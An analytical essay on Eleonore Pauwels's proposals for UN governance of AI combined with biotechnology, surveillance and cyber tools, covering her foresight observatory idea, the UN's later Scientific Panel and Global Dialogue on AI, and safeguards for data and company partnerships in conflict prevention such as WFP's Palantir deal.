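# Eleonore Pauwels's proposals for UN governance of converging technology risks

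## Pauwels's case for UN action on combined technologies

Eleonore Pauwels is a policy researcher who studies how combining artificial intelligence (AI) with other powerful technologies, such as genomics, biometrics, robotics and cyber tools, affects security and human rights. She calls this combination AI convergence. Since 2018 she has argued that the United Nations should try to foresee its risks and help write the rules. She places most of this work within the UN's prevention agenda, its effort to avert conflicts and crises.

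Her interest in the subject predates her work for the UN. She was an official at the European Commission, in a directorate that dealt with science, economy and society. She also spent ten years at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, where she led the Anticipatory Intelligence Lab, according to the Global Center's staff profile, *Eleonore Pauwels*. Her later argument already appears in the publications listed in the Wilson Center's *Eleonore Pauwels*. They include a 2016 brief on the harm that poor cybersecurity does to biotechnology, and 2017 briefs on AI and genome editing, connected laboratories, and a race between the United States and China in AI and genomics.

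In 2018 and 2019 Pauwels was a research fellow at the Centre for Policy Research of the United Nations University, a think tank inside the UN system. There she led the AI and Global Governance Platform, which collected contributions from researchers, officials and companies. One question in its launch text, the university's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Governance*, was what role, "if any", a system built around states could have in governing AI. The platform took its mandate from the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018), which committed the UN to supporting dialogue on norms, among other things.

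Pauwels then became a senior fellow at the Global Center on Cooperative Security and has continued to work on the same theme. She testified at the Biological Weapons Convention in 2019 and before the US Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in 2021, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Eléonore Pauwels*. Her more recent paper for the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, *Cybersecuring the Modern Bioeconomy*, examines how combining AI, biotechnology and quantum computing could expose scientific systems to espionage and data manipulation.

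The best short statement of Pauwels's case for UN action is a December 2018 article in the UN's magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018).

### What changes when AI joins another technology

In an interview for the Global Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence and the Work of the UN* (2018), Pauwels described AI by itself as "just a form of enhanced computation", but she was interested in its convergence with other fields. In a medical example from the interview, AI would help doctors spot new diseases and epidemics early by searching for biomarkers, the measurable biological signs of illness. Pauwels thought this a tremendous opportunity, but she also saw "obvious risks in connecting bio labs with each other". An intruder could get in through the same links that would make the tool useful. An inspector who checked only the algorithm or a single laboratory would miss this risk.

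The *UN Chronicle* article gives more examples, some hopeful and some not. Zipline combined AI and robotics in autonomous drones that carried vaccines and other supplies to rural hospitals in Africa. Deep learning algorithms, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, were diagnosing retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in parts of rural India that lacked eye doctors. Pauwels adds that the same algorithms could search genomic data for markers of cancer.

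Pauwels's most disturbing example is government-sponsored databases of faces, genomes and financial records, linked to people's credit ratings, jobs and "loyalty rankings". In one case, collectors took photographs and saliva from 5,000 school students without informed consent. A government that combined these data could use facial recognition to find a person with a low loyalty ranking in a crowd, then use DNA records to identify that person's relatives.

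Some of these examples support the argument better than others. Diagnosing eye disease from pictures uses AI for a medical task, and ordinary medical regulation seems sufficient for that. Convergence seems to be a distinct problem only where linking technologies creates a power or weakness that neither had before, as with the joined databases or the connected laboratories. Pauwels calls both kinds of case convergence, which makes the problem look wider than her evidence supports.

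She also has a more philosophical reason for looking past the algorithm. A dual-use technology can serve beneficial or harmful ends, or civilian or military ones, depending on who uses it. In *The Ethical Anatomy of Artificial Intelligence*, Pauwels (2018) took up the view that complex technologies are "dual-nature, not just dual-use". On this view, designers' choices favour some people and outcomes before anyone uses the technology. Her example is facial recognition that fails on darker skin, as Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab had demonstrated at a UN University symposium. Such a system can do harm even if nobody misuses it. If that is right, keeping technology from people who would misuse it isn't enough, and somebody also has to examine the design.

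### Why a body made of states struggles

Pauwels begins her case for UN action with access to the converging technologies, which she writes are increasingly "decentralized, beyond State control, and available to a wide range of actors". Deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people's voices and faces, are her most persuasive evidence. On the eve of an election, a false video could show officials laundering money, or warn of an epidemic that doesn't exist. Pauwels thinks that forgeries like these, which can be made without the resources of an army or a ministry, could lead to international escalation.

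Much of the article's other evidence points the opposite way, though. Governments sponsor the databases of faces and genomes. Germany banned a smart doll named My Friend Cayla after it turned out to be sending children's voices and emotional data to the cloud. In her earlier essay, Pauwels estimated that about 0.004% of humanity, or roughly 300,000 people in 2018, had the knowledge and power to build advanced AI. The two pictures are compatible if few people can build these systems but many can use them after release. Pauwels doesn't make this distinction in the article, but it matters because a determined state can regulate a small group of builders.

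Pauwels writes that the private sector owns the necessary data "almost exclusively" and understands the algorithms better than public bodies do. A UN human rights monitor who suspects that a system is manipulating or profiling people may therefore lack both the records and the skill to prove it. In an interview for UN News' *Artificial Intelligence raises ethical, policy challenges*, Pauwels also pointed to a conflict of interest, because the multinationals that control the data are in charge of its security. She later set out rules for partnerships with such companies.

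Pauwels also describes "atomized responsibility", meaning that states now share moral responsibility for AI in security matters with developers, users and hackers. The election video illustrates this. One group releases the software, someone else makes the clip, and a third person breaks into a broadcaster's account to spread it. A foreign ministry that wants to protest has no obvious counterpart. Pauwels gives the idea only a few lines and offers no method for dividing the blame. States also still have a role when moral responsibility is shared, because the government of the country where the developer or hacker lives can choose whether to legislate and prosecute.

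This is awkward for the UN because its members are states and it works mainly between them. If firms hold the evidence and scattered individuals do the damage, an organisation that deals with governments will miss much of what happens. Pauwels even suggests that new forms of "social and biological control" could require a new framework for monitoring the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Pauwels again treats states as the main danger when she warns of "cyber-colonization", in which powerful states use AI and biotechnology to understand, and potentially control, the populations and ecosystems of other countries. In July 2018 she had expected states with AI know-how to "commodify" other countries' biological data, which is mostly a worry about who profits, but by December she was also worried about control.

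In this kind of colonization, a state or a large platform would gather genetic, medical and behavioural data from abroad and use algorithms to find patterns that the people who supplied the data can't find for themselves. It would gain an economic, medical or military advantage, and the suppliers would have no means of doing the same in return. Pauwels judges this "increasingly likely", but she names no state that has done it. The article also does little to explain how understanding a population would lead to controlling it, beyond citing behavioural nudging and targeted propaganda. The unequal trade in biological data is the stronger part of her idea, and it leads to her later proposals on biotechnology and poorer countries.

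### Three functions for the UN, and who might refuse them

Pauwels gives the UN three functions. The first is foresight, the structured study of possible futures to guide decisions now. She wants it to be inclusive, covering the problems of many different countries, because of the gap between what she calls "tech-leaders" and "tech-takers", which she wants the UN to bridge. A country that buys its surveillance cameras from abroad will have different concerns from the country that sells them, and scenarios written only by the seller will leave out the buyer's concerns. The following year, the United Nations University report *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* (2019) developed this into a recommendation for a foresight capacity inside the UN, the Global Foresight Observatory.

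The second function is to negotiate norms. The third is to develop standards for monitoring and coordination, with some form of oversight. Pauwels ties this third function mainly to human rights. National governments, regional bodies and companies were all writing their own rules, and UN entities would check that these rules were compatible. She also asks the UN to offer a forum where large technology platforms could cooperate with states and civil society.

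Pauwels's plan is sketchy. She leaves the work to "an array of entities" without saying which would do what. She proposes no budget or inspection power, and she doesn't explain what would happen if a monitor found a violation.

David Li, the founder of the Shenzhen Open Innovation Lab, raised a different difficulty in his joint Global Observatory interview with Pauwels. He complained that people talk about AI as if it were a nuclear bomb that somebody could contain, monitor and supervise. The conversation then turns to who should manage it, he argued, and any group with a stake in the answer may end up treating people as data. Li preferred to give local users open tools, such as cheap open-source devices for detecting malaria. Pauwels agreed with him about local innovation and had praised his "AI from the street" elsewhere. But his objection does count against her third function, which requires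 an overseer, because she doesn't say how to keep that overseer honest.

Pauwels acknowledges political obstacles to UN action. Nationalist agendas were reducing multilateral bodies' ability to play a meaningful part in governing AI. Large companies might see little value in multilateral approaches to technologies they regarded as lucrative and proprietary. Powerful member states might prefer to lock in their own advantages and rules and resist UN involvement, particularly in military applications.

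Pauwels answers that the UN can still act as a broker and build "collaborative, transparent networks". That seems too weak for the problem she has just described, because a forum gives companies no reason to open their data and military powers no reason to accept monitors. The obstacles also affect the three functions differently. The UN can run a foresight exercise even if the strongest states ignore it, but a norm has little effect without their agreement, and monitoring requires their active cooperation. That may be why foresight was the function she soon developed into a concrete proposal.

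### Is this really a new era?

Pauwels's case depends on the claim that technological convergence is unprecedented. "We have entered an era of technological convergence", she writes, noting that states founded the UN many decades before this revolution. A more recent study by Natorski (2025), a political scientist at Maastricht University, gives some reason to be careful with such language. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he examined texts agreed in forums such as the UN, the OECD and the G7, and found three assumptions running through them. His analysis concerns official documents and does not respond to Pauwels directly, but it bears on the general outlook she shares with them.

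He calls the first assumption epochalism, the belief that AI opens a new age in which past solutions no longer apply. The second is determinism, the belief that this age is coming whatever anyone does. The third is dialectics, the habit of pairing every promised benefit with a matching danger. Together, these assumptions make it look reckless not to act urgently, and they justify creating new institutions or renovating old ones.

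In her *UN Chronicle* article, Pauwels calls the risks "unprecedented" and describes AI as equally likely to empower and to disempower people, but she doesn't explain how anyone could know that the odds are even. Yet she proposes to address these risks through renewed interest in the UN Charter, which dates from 1945, and through the work of existing UN entities.

The charge of determinism seems to apply to Pauwels only in the milder form that Natorski describes, in which the technology is bound to arrive and the only open question is how to make the result desirable. The article makes many flat predictions, for instance that AI systems "will also watch, record and evaluate us". Yet Pauwels had written a few months earlier that scientific and societal actors produce technology together, and her whole programme, including its use of foresight, assumes that people can still change the design.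 The milder form of determinism tends to leave out the option of refusing a particular combination altogether. Germany did this when it banned the doll, but Pauwels mentions the ban only in passing.

Natorski's other main finding, about who makes the decisions, is a harder test of Pauwels's case. He followed AI agreements from agenda-setting to implementation and found that governments had the decisive voice at each stage, while companies, experts and civil society groups were usually consulted. When the Council of Europe drafted its AI convention, the states excluded observers from the most sensitive talks at the request of the United States. In the negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology, outside groups received updates and exchanged views on the drafts while the states bargained over the text.

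Natorski studied who writes international commitments, whereas Pauwels was talking about who can get hold of the technology, so his evidence doesn't refute her claim that the tools are "beyond State control". States could dominate every negotiation and still fail to stop a forger with a laptop. He also leaves open how far companies shape governments' positions indirectly. But his evidence weakens her explanation of why the UN struggles. If governments still make the decisions, an organisation of governments is not a bad place to make them, and the problem is more what the governments want.

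On that point, her list of obstacles holds up better than her theory. Natorski concludes that the UN is only one more layer, alongside smaller groupings such as the G7 and the OECD to which states attach different weight. The record is mixed on military AI, where she expected the most resistance. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against. A resolution on autonomous weapons passed the same month by 166 votes to 3, but China, India and Israel were among the 15 states that abstained. Neither resolution is binding, so the large majorities show that most states will discuss military AI at the UN, but not that the strongest states would let the UN monitor them.

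## A UN-led foresight observatory and the UN's later AI bodies

Pauwels set out her plan for a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence in *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks*, a 76-page report that United Nations University published in April 2019.

United Nations University describes the foresight observatory as a "constellation" of public and private bodies. A strategic foresight team inside the UN would convene them, and they would all use the same method, writing several scenarios and working out what they need to do now to be ready for each. A shared method matters because a health agency and a technology company that ran separate exercises would probably start from different assumptions, and nobody could compare the results.

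The Observatory would write scenarios tailored to particular risks, identify and involve the organisations that have a part in a given combination of technologies, and develop responsible ways to use technology for prevention. The university's summary does not specify the Observatory's staffing, budget or procedures.

### A forged epidemic as an illustration

The illustration below applies the three tasks to Pauwels's example of a forged video about a non-existent epidemic, but the details are not hers.

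Suppose the video shows a health minister announcing an outbreak of fever in a port city, two days before an election. The team and its partners would start by writing several versions of what happens next. In one, the ministry denies the story within an hour and few people notice. In another, a neighbouring country closes its border before anyone has checked. In a worse version, an intruder alters a laboratory's test records, so the ministry's own data seem to confirm the outbreak. Only this last version involves convergence in the strict sense, because the video and the altered records reinforce each other.

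The partners should also write a version in which the epidemic is real and the minister dismisses genuine footage as fake. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN created six years after Pauwels's report, calls the advantage bad actors gain from this kind of doubt the "liar's dividend".

The scenarios then show who needs to be involved. The health ministry, the World Health Organization and the platform that carries the video are obvious choices. The laboratory's computer staff, border officials in the neighbouring country and local radio stations are also needed, though a list of "AI stakeholders" would probably have left them all out.

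In the 2019 report, Pauwels expected algorithms, working alongside human and political expertise, to help investigate forgeries. To use technology for prevention, the partners might therefore test a tool for checking footage and agree on a way for the ministry to publish laboratory results that outsiders can verify. They might also agree on who should call whom, which would cost little and might well be more useful than the detection tool.

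### How the UN came to have a Panel and a Dialogue

The UN created other AI bodies instead of the Observatory. Secretary-General António Guterres set out a plan for an advisory body on AI in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, and he appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and member states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact that September. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325.

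The documents don't show that Pauwels's proposal led to the UN's later work on AI and global risks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites *Governing AI for Humanity* and the Compact when it explains why the UN is the right home for its work. The *UN Global Risk Report*, a survey of global dangers with scenarios, credits its concept to *Our Common Agenda*, which Guterres issued in 2021.

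Others also promoted foresight at the UN. The Millennium Project's *UN Foresight Elements report* (2022) discussed a futures lab where public and private forecasters could work together. Finland paid for a strategic foresight project at UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's innovation lab. In 2025 the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, proposed a Global AI Foresight Network, which comes closest to the Observatory, at least in name. The record supports crediting Pauwels only with being early.

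The new bodies also differ from her proposal in what they do:

| | Global Foresight Observatory (proposed 2019) | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue | UN Global Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes | A foresight team inside the UN | The General Assembly | The General Assembly, with two ambassadors as co-chairs | The UN, on the Secretary-General's idea |
| Who takes part | Public and private bodies | 40 scientists and experts, in a personal capacity | Governments, with companies, academics and civil society | Survey respondents from governments, companies, academia and civil society |
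| Method | Shared foresight method and scenarios | Assessment of existing evidence | Consultations and plenary debate | Survey, then four scenarios |
| Biotechnology | Part of AI convergence | Brief treatment; misuse by non-state actors is an evidence gap | Not one of the four themes | Biorisks and a new pandemic, listed separately from AI |
| Military uses | In scope through dual-use technology | Outside the mandate | Outside the mandate | Not the subject of any of the four scenarios |
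| Output | Scenarios and approaches to prevention | Annual reports and thematic briefs | Co-chairs' summary | Published report |
| Power to act | None in the summary | None | None | None |

The Global Risk Report is the closest in method to the proposed observatory. According to the United Nations' *Foresight Scenario Building Methodology*, the report's team took the ten risks that survey respondents saw as most interconnected and built four scenarios from them. In "Breakdown", states fail to act together and natural hazards cascade. In "Status Quo", the response to a global disinformation attack is uncoordinated. In "Progress", better cooperation lessens the impact of a new pandemic, and in "Breakthrough", strong cooperation overcomes a cybersecurity incident.

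The scenarios differ in both the danger and the level of cooperation, so a reader can't tell whether the world copes better in "Breakthrough" because states cooperated or because a cyber incident is easier to handle than a pandemic. Scenarios tailored to one case, as Pauwels wanted, could use the same forged video each time and vary only the response.

The survey also separates risks that Pauwels would treat together. According to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, respondents thought the dangers from AI and frontier technologies were most likely in the years to 2031, and a new pandemic was most likely from 2032 to 2039. A timeline with one risk per period cannot show harm that AI and biology cause together.

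The Global Dialogue is a meeting whose first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, had warned against two days of scripted national statements in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026). The co-chairs produced an 18-page summary, and a second session will be held in New York in May 2027.

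In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij points to the Dialogue's main difficulty, which is that including every country gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than what all of them already accept. The Observatory looks like the better design in this respect, because participants who reject a scenario can write another one, whereas a negotiated text needs agreement.

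### Biology at the edge of the Panel's work

The July 2026 preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contains little about AI combined with biology. In its most direct statement on the subject, part of a list of evidence gaps, the Panel writes that studies show AI is gradually lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately created pandemic "remain poorly understood".

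Resolution 79/325 also limits both the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain", which the Panel takes to exclude chemical and biological misuse insofar as it concerns the military. The Panel may therefore study whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it could help a state's weapons programme. This boundary depends on who the user is, and a scientist who finds a dangerous capability in a dual-use technology can't know that.

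Pauwels and the Panel also disagree about timing. Pauwels wrote in 2018 that the era of convergence had already begun, while the Panel lists AI's convergence with biotechnology and quantum computing among its long-term trajectories. Yet the Panel also reports that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has covered more than 200 million of them and that over 3 million researchers use the results, which suggests that AI and biology are already converging. The Panel may have a deeper merging of the fields in mind, but it doesn't explain the difference. Biology is also missing from the topics it gives for future briefs, although that list is open-ended.

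The Panel's caution is reasonable, since a scientific body ought to admit when the evidence is thin. But the Panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for good evidence may get it too late to use it. Scenarios are one way to prepare in the meantime, since they only have to be plausible. This is the best argument for an Observatory that works alongside the Panel, and it is stronger now than in 2019.

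### Can foresight change decisions without authority?

Nobody would have to act on the Observatory's scenarios. In the forged epidemic example, the neighbouring government could read the scenario and still close the border.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, is hopeful about similar expert bodies. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that scientific assessments of climate change and biodiversity can spur collective action when they combine political legitimacy with scientific credibility. But climate scientists report to governments that already have a treaty to negotiate under. There is no equivalent treaty for AI, and an Observatory would only provide warnings.

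Food aid offers a more useful comparison. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes systems in which a forecast of drought or crop failure triggers cash payments before families run out of ways to cope. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that people in these programmes eat more regularly and sell fewer of their possessions. The forecasters have no authority over anyone, but their forecasts lead to action because funders have agreed in advance how to respond to them.

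Pauwels's 2018 article for the United Nations describes the World Bank's Famine Action Mechanism, which uses AI to detect when a food crisis is about to become a famine and links the warning to financing. The summary of the Observatory describes no such link. It ends with approaches to prevention that nobody has promised to carry out. This is the biggest weakness in the design as the university presents it, though it looks fixable.

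Setting a trigger would be harder for a forgery than for a famine, because forecasters can regularly track rainfall and grain prices, while a fake video comes without warning. The partners could still agree on a trigger that applies after a video appears. For example, neighbouring states might promise that once a health ministry disputes an outbreak video, they will wait for an independent laboratory result before restricting travel. They would be more likely to keep this promise if they had helped write the scenario, but they could still break it.

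The Global Risk Report's respondents saw similar obstacles. According to IISD, the barriers to joint action they named include poor prioritisation of risks, weak accountability, mistrust and gaps in information. An Observatory could help fill the information gaps and perhaps help set priorities, but it could do nothing about weak accountability.

### What companies would share

The Observatory depends on private bodies and what they are willing to reveal. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to give them, and that without independent assessment, the assurance of safety rests largely on "developer goodwill".

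Getting executives to attend wouldn't be difficult, but it's unclear what they would contribute. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a commission launched in July 2026 that brings together heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Anthropic and other firms.

Companies share sensitive knowledge under some conditions. In April 2026 AI developers gave organisations they had chosen access to new models that could find flaws in widely used software. These organisations could repair the flaws, and the developers held the models back from general release. Tanner and colleagues note that five developers also have testing agreements with a US government centre. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Companies would be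 less willing to share such knowledge with a UN network than with the chosen organisations or the US government, because the network would include their competitors and their governments' rivals.

Some company leaders say they want more international sharing. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at a Security Council meeting that September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for fast systems for reporting AI incidents and secure channels for sharing warnings about new threats. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, wanted a common definition of an incident. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that all countries agree to ban using AI to develop biological weapons, which is closer to Pauwels's concerns than anything in the Panel's plans.

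Incident reports cover events that have already happened, but foresight requires companies to disclose what they expect their next systems to be able to do. Companies would be especially reluctant to let competitors learn this. An Observatory could probably get incident data and general warnings, but unless companies had a legal duty to disclose their expectations, it would have to base its scenarios about unreleased systems largely on guesswork.

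### How the United States and China have responded

These limits would matter less if the governments closest to the companies backed the UN's work. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. The Panel's 40 members include two each from the United States and China, though they serve as individuals.

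Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part in the Geneva Dialogue only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Less than two weeks earlier, the United States had held its own summit on supply chains for chips and AI, where it and 34 other countries issued a joint statement in favour of growth. The administration seems willing to attend the UN's meetings but is building its partnerships elsewhere.

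China has been more supportive in public. The state news agency's report on the Dialogue, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Zhang, 2026), presents the meeting as a call for inclusive global governance. Yet China is also setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. Within weeks of the Geneva session, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues see this as a sign that China wants to build an alternative structure. China can support both the Dialogue and the new organization, but its officials may prefer to take difficult questions to the one it leads.

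Many countries in the UN process therefore use AI but do not build the leading systems. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, told Kawamori in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* that the concentration of frontier developers in two countries "leaves other countries with a lot of questions". An Observatory could still be useful to these countries, since a health ministry, for example, can prepare for a faked epidemic without knowing how the software used to fake it works.

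Even these countries might not want the scenarios Pauwels had in mind. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The mandates are also short. The Panel has three years, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue.

Three weeks after the Geneva meeting, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government supporting an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

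## Rules for data and technology companies in conflict prevention

A foresight exercise can prepare governments for a type of crisis, but a UN envoy also needs to know where the next one is likely to start. Pauwels (2020) considered how AI might help with this, and what rules the UN would need before relying on it, in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention*, a policy brief for the Global Center on Cooperative Security.

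Preventive diplomacy is diplomatic action to keep disputes from turning violent or spreading. It depends on early warning, which Pauwels thought could come from data capture technologies such as biometric readers, cameras, drones and social media monitoring. Phone records and satellite images would help too. An algorithm would estimate what is normal for a place, such as how many people use a road each day, and flag departures from it, such as families leaving a district or a surge of hate speech against an ethnic group. An analyst could compare the alert with reports from local staff, and an envoy could visit before fighting began.

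Pauwels's most hopeful case is Uganda, where UN Global Pulse used machine learning to analyse radio broadcasts during a refugee crisis. She concludes that such analysis could give early warning, but doesn't say how many crises the project detected in advance or how often it was wrong. *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention* (Albrecht 2023), a study for United Nations University, describes a later Global Pulse tool, Qatalog, which processed public radio and Twitter posts in 39 languages. It tracked current and past trends but made no predictions.

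Data collected to protect people can also expose them. Armed groups may retaliate against anyone they suspect of informing the UN, and could use phone data to help find those people. Pauwels reports that officials giving medical aid to Syrian refugees in Greece collected no personal data from patients because they feared the Syrian military might steal it.

In Syria, aid organisations gave the UN the locations of hospitals and other civilian sites, and the UN passed them to the warring parties so that they would not attack those sites, a system it calls deconfliction. In 2019, six attacks in the northwest hit sites or aid movements covered by the system. In July of that year, Mark Lowcock, the UN's humanitarian chief, told the Security Council that the system was not proving effective. Pauwels presents the case as a threat of data misuse, but her brief doesn't show that the attackers used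 the list to choose targets. They may have already known where the hospitals were and ignored the list. Either way, the UN had given the list to the parties on purpose, so better cybersecurity would not have solved the problem.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Even a fairly good warning tool can produce mostly false alarms, because serious violence is rare in most places. In an invented example, a region has 1,000 districts, and 10 of them will see violence next month. A tool correctly flags 8 of the 10 but wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, which is 99 districts. The UN receives 107 alerts, of which 8, or about 7%, are right.

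The tool classifies 899 of the 1,000 districts correctly, so the company selling it could truthfully call it 90% accurate, but a tool that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. A buyer should ask what share of the alerts are right and how many outbreaks the tool misses. If the company cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, there would be about 10 false alerts, and 44% of all alerts would be right.

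A flagged district has a 7% chance of violence, compared with 1% for a district chosen at random, so an alert is still informative. Whether 7% is good enough depends on what the UN does next. Making 107 phone calls to reach 8 districts in danger would be well worth the effort, but sending the list to the national army would be a serious mistake because it would put 99 peaceful districts under suspicion.

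Pauwels warns about false positives and automation bias, the tendency to stop questioning what an automated system suggests. She doesn't say what error rate would be acceptable. Albrecht cites research for the UN's peacekeeping department that found few, if any, social media tools that gave locations precise enough for peacekeepers to act on. He is more positive about academic systems such as ViEWS, which estimates how likely deadly political violence is each month in squares of Africa 55 kilometres across. He writes that collaboration with academia has produced tools that predict conflict accurately, but he gives no false-alarm rates for them.

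### Palantir and the problem of dependence

Pauwels wants the UN to work more closely with the technology companies that hold much of the data and supply many of the tools. This leaves the UN relying on systems it can't fully inspect, from suppliers who may use what they learn for other purposes.

One of her examples is Palantir, a US data-analytics company whose customers include the US military and intelligence agencies. In 2019 the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, began a five-year partnership with Palantir to improve its logistics, not to forecast conflict. WFP was buying 3 million metric tons of food a year, and it argued in its announcement that even small efficiencies could save a lot of money at that scale.

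WFP has since renewed the partnership for another five years. *Drop Palantir* (Global Digital Justice Forum, 2026), an open letter from campaigners, dates the renewal to July 2026, but *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) described WFP as still preparing to renew as of 10 August. WFP is also preparing to lead supply-chain reforms across the UN, according to the version of the letter that APC republished in October (*Drop Palantir*, 2026). Other agencies could therefore come to depend on Palantir.

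The renewal followed a critical internal audit from August 2025. According to the petition *Tell the UN World Food Programme Drop Palantir*, France 24 and PassBlue revealed the leaked audit on 7 August 2026. The Global Digital Justice Forum reports that the auditors rated the privacy and risk-management failures "high priority" and found no clear exit strategy. An earlier legal audit reportedly flagged contract wording that let Palantir use data for "performance improvement", which might include improving its commercial products.

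WFP denies that any beneficiary data pass through Palantir's software. The campaigners reply that WFP's own reporting lists the Palantir-built system among the applications used with SCOPE, its registry of aid recipients. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* describes the beneficiary data as aggregate, so WFP may be right that no names are involved. But delivery routes and the places where hungry people gather are sensitive even without names. The Syrian deconfliction list also identified places. The campaigners acknowledge that there is no proof that anyone has used WFP's data to restrict access to food.

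Pauwels doesn't think companies can solve this problem by regulating themselves. She makes three criticisms of the AI ethics principles that many of them published in 2018 and 2019. Most of the principles came from organisations led from the global North, and they often left out the priorities of the global South and of people living through conflict. They still had to be turned into practices that outsiders could oversee and test. Companies also rarely understood technological convergence when they set their standards.

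Pauwels proposes that UN agencies, civil society and companies work out better rules together, under international human rights and humanitarian law and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. This is a sensible basis for negotiation, but it doesn't give a UN buyer access to a supplier's software. The buyer has to demand access and be willing to leave if the company refuses, which is hard without an exit strategy. Responsible Data's 2019 open letter to WFP had already asked for third-party audits, open procurement and a transparent contract. More than seven years later, campaigners are still asking WFP to disclose the contract.

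A company may also withdraw its services. Martínez and Hiebert (2025) report in *Techno Solutionism and the Business of Conflict in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account in May 2025, after President Trump imposed sanctions over the court's investigation of Israel. Microsoft also manages cloud systems for several UN agencies and is developing a dashboard to give the UN human rights office early warning of violations.

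### What the safeguards would require

The 2020 brief also contains more specific safeguards. Pauwels addresses them to the UN and its member states in general and seldom says who could refuse permission, so the last column below is partly inferred from her aims.

| Safeguard | Who acts | When | What could stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of harm | UN prevention bodies, with civil society and companies | Before choosing a tool | Failure to show that its use respects human rights |
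| Human rights impact assessment | The UN body responsible, with rights experts and outside groups | From design through use | A serious harm that the project can't prevent |
| Purpose limitation | Everyone who collects, stores or shares the data | At collection and before each new use | A use outside the original purpose |
| Phase-gate reviews | Companies, policymakers, and aid and prevention staff | Between stages, and after launch | A failed review |
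| Contractual limits | The UN buyer and the supplier | At signing, then throughout the contract | Refusal or breach of the terms |
| Independent evaluation | Outside evaluators | During use | Poor predictions, bias or misuse |
| Grievance and remedy | Affected people, courts and human rights bodies | Planned before launch, used after harm | A court order, or a risk of harm that nobody could repair |

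Pauwels uses the term "theory of harm" for an agreed method of weighing a technology's benefits against its harm to civilian security and human rights. She leaves the method for others to develop. In the invented example, it would have to compare the value of 8 useful warnings with the harm of suspecting 99 peaceful districts. Pauwels would allow dual-use tools in conflict prevention only when their users can demonstrate compliance with human rights.

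A human rights impact assessment would apply the method to a particular tool, including the way staff record the data. Albrecht describes how the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of Congo simplified the entry form for SAGE, its incident database, and merged many Mayi-Mayi militias into one category. An algorithm trained on those records could link attacks by unrelated groups. Assessments are more effective when a court can act on the risks they are meant to identify. Pauwels (2022), in *Counterterrorism and Violence Prevention*, notes a 2021 ruling that the rollout of Kenya's biometric identity programme was unconstitutional, after concerns that the government had no plan to protect the data.

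Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another. The rule is difficult to follow in early warning, which often combines data that people gave for other reasons. The Security Council added to the difficulty with a 2017 resolution, described in Pauwels's 2022 brief, that requires states to collect biometric data to identify terrorists. The brief also calls for states to pool the data they hold. Albrecht, drawing on the researcher Rainer Mühlhoff, adds that predictions about a person rest mostly on other people's data. An algorithm may therefore flag a village that never gave the UN any information because it resembles villages that did, and purpose limitation would do little to protect it.

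Phase-gate reviews are checkpoints that a project must pass before it moves to the next stage. The invented warning tool might first be tested on past conflicts, then in a trial where analysts see its alerts but nobody acts on them. Reviewers might approve it for deciding whom to call but not for deciding where to send troops. Pauwels would require the participants to consider possible misuse at every stage, but she doesn't give anyone the power to stop a project from advancing.

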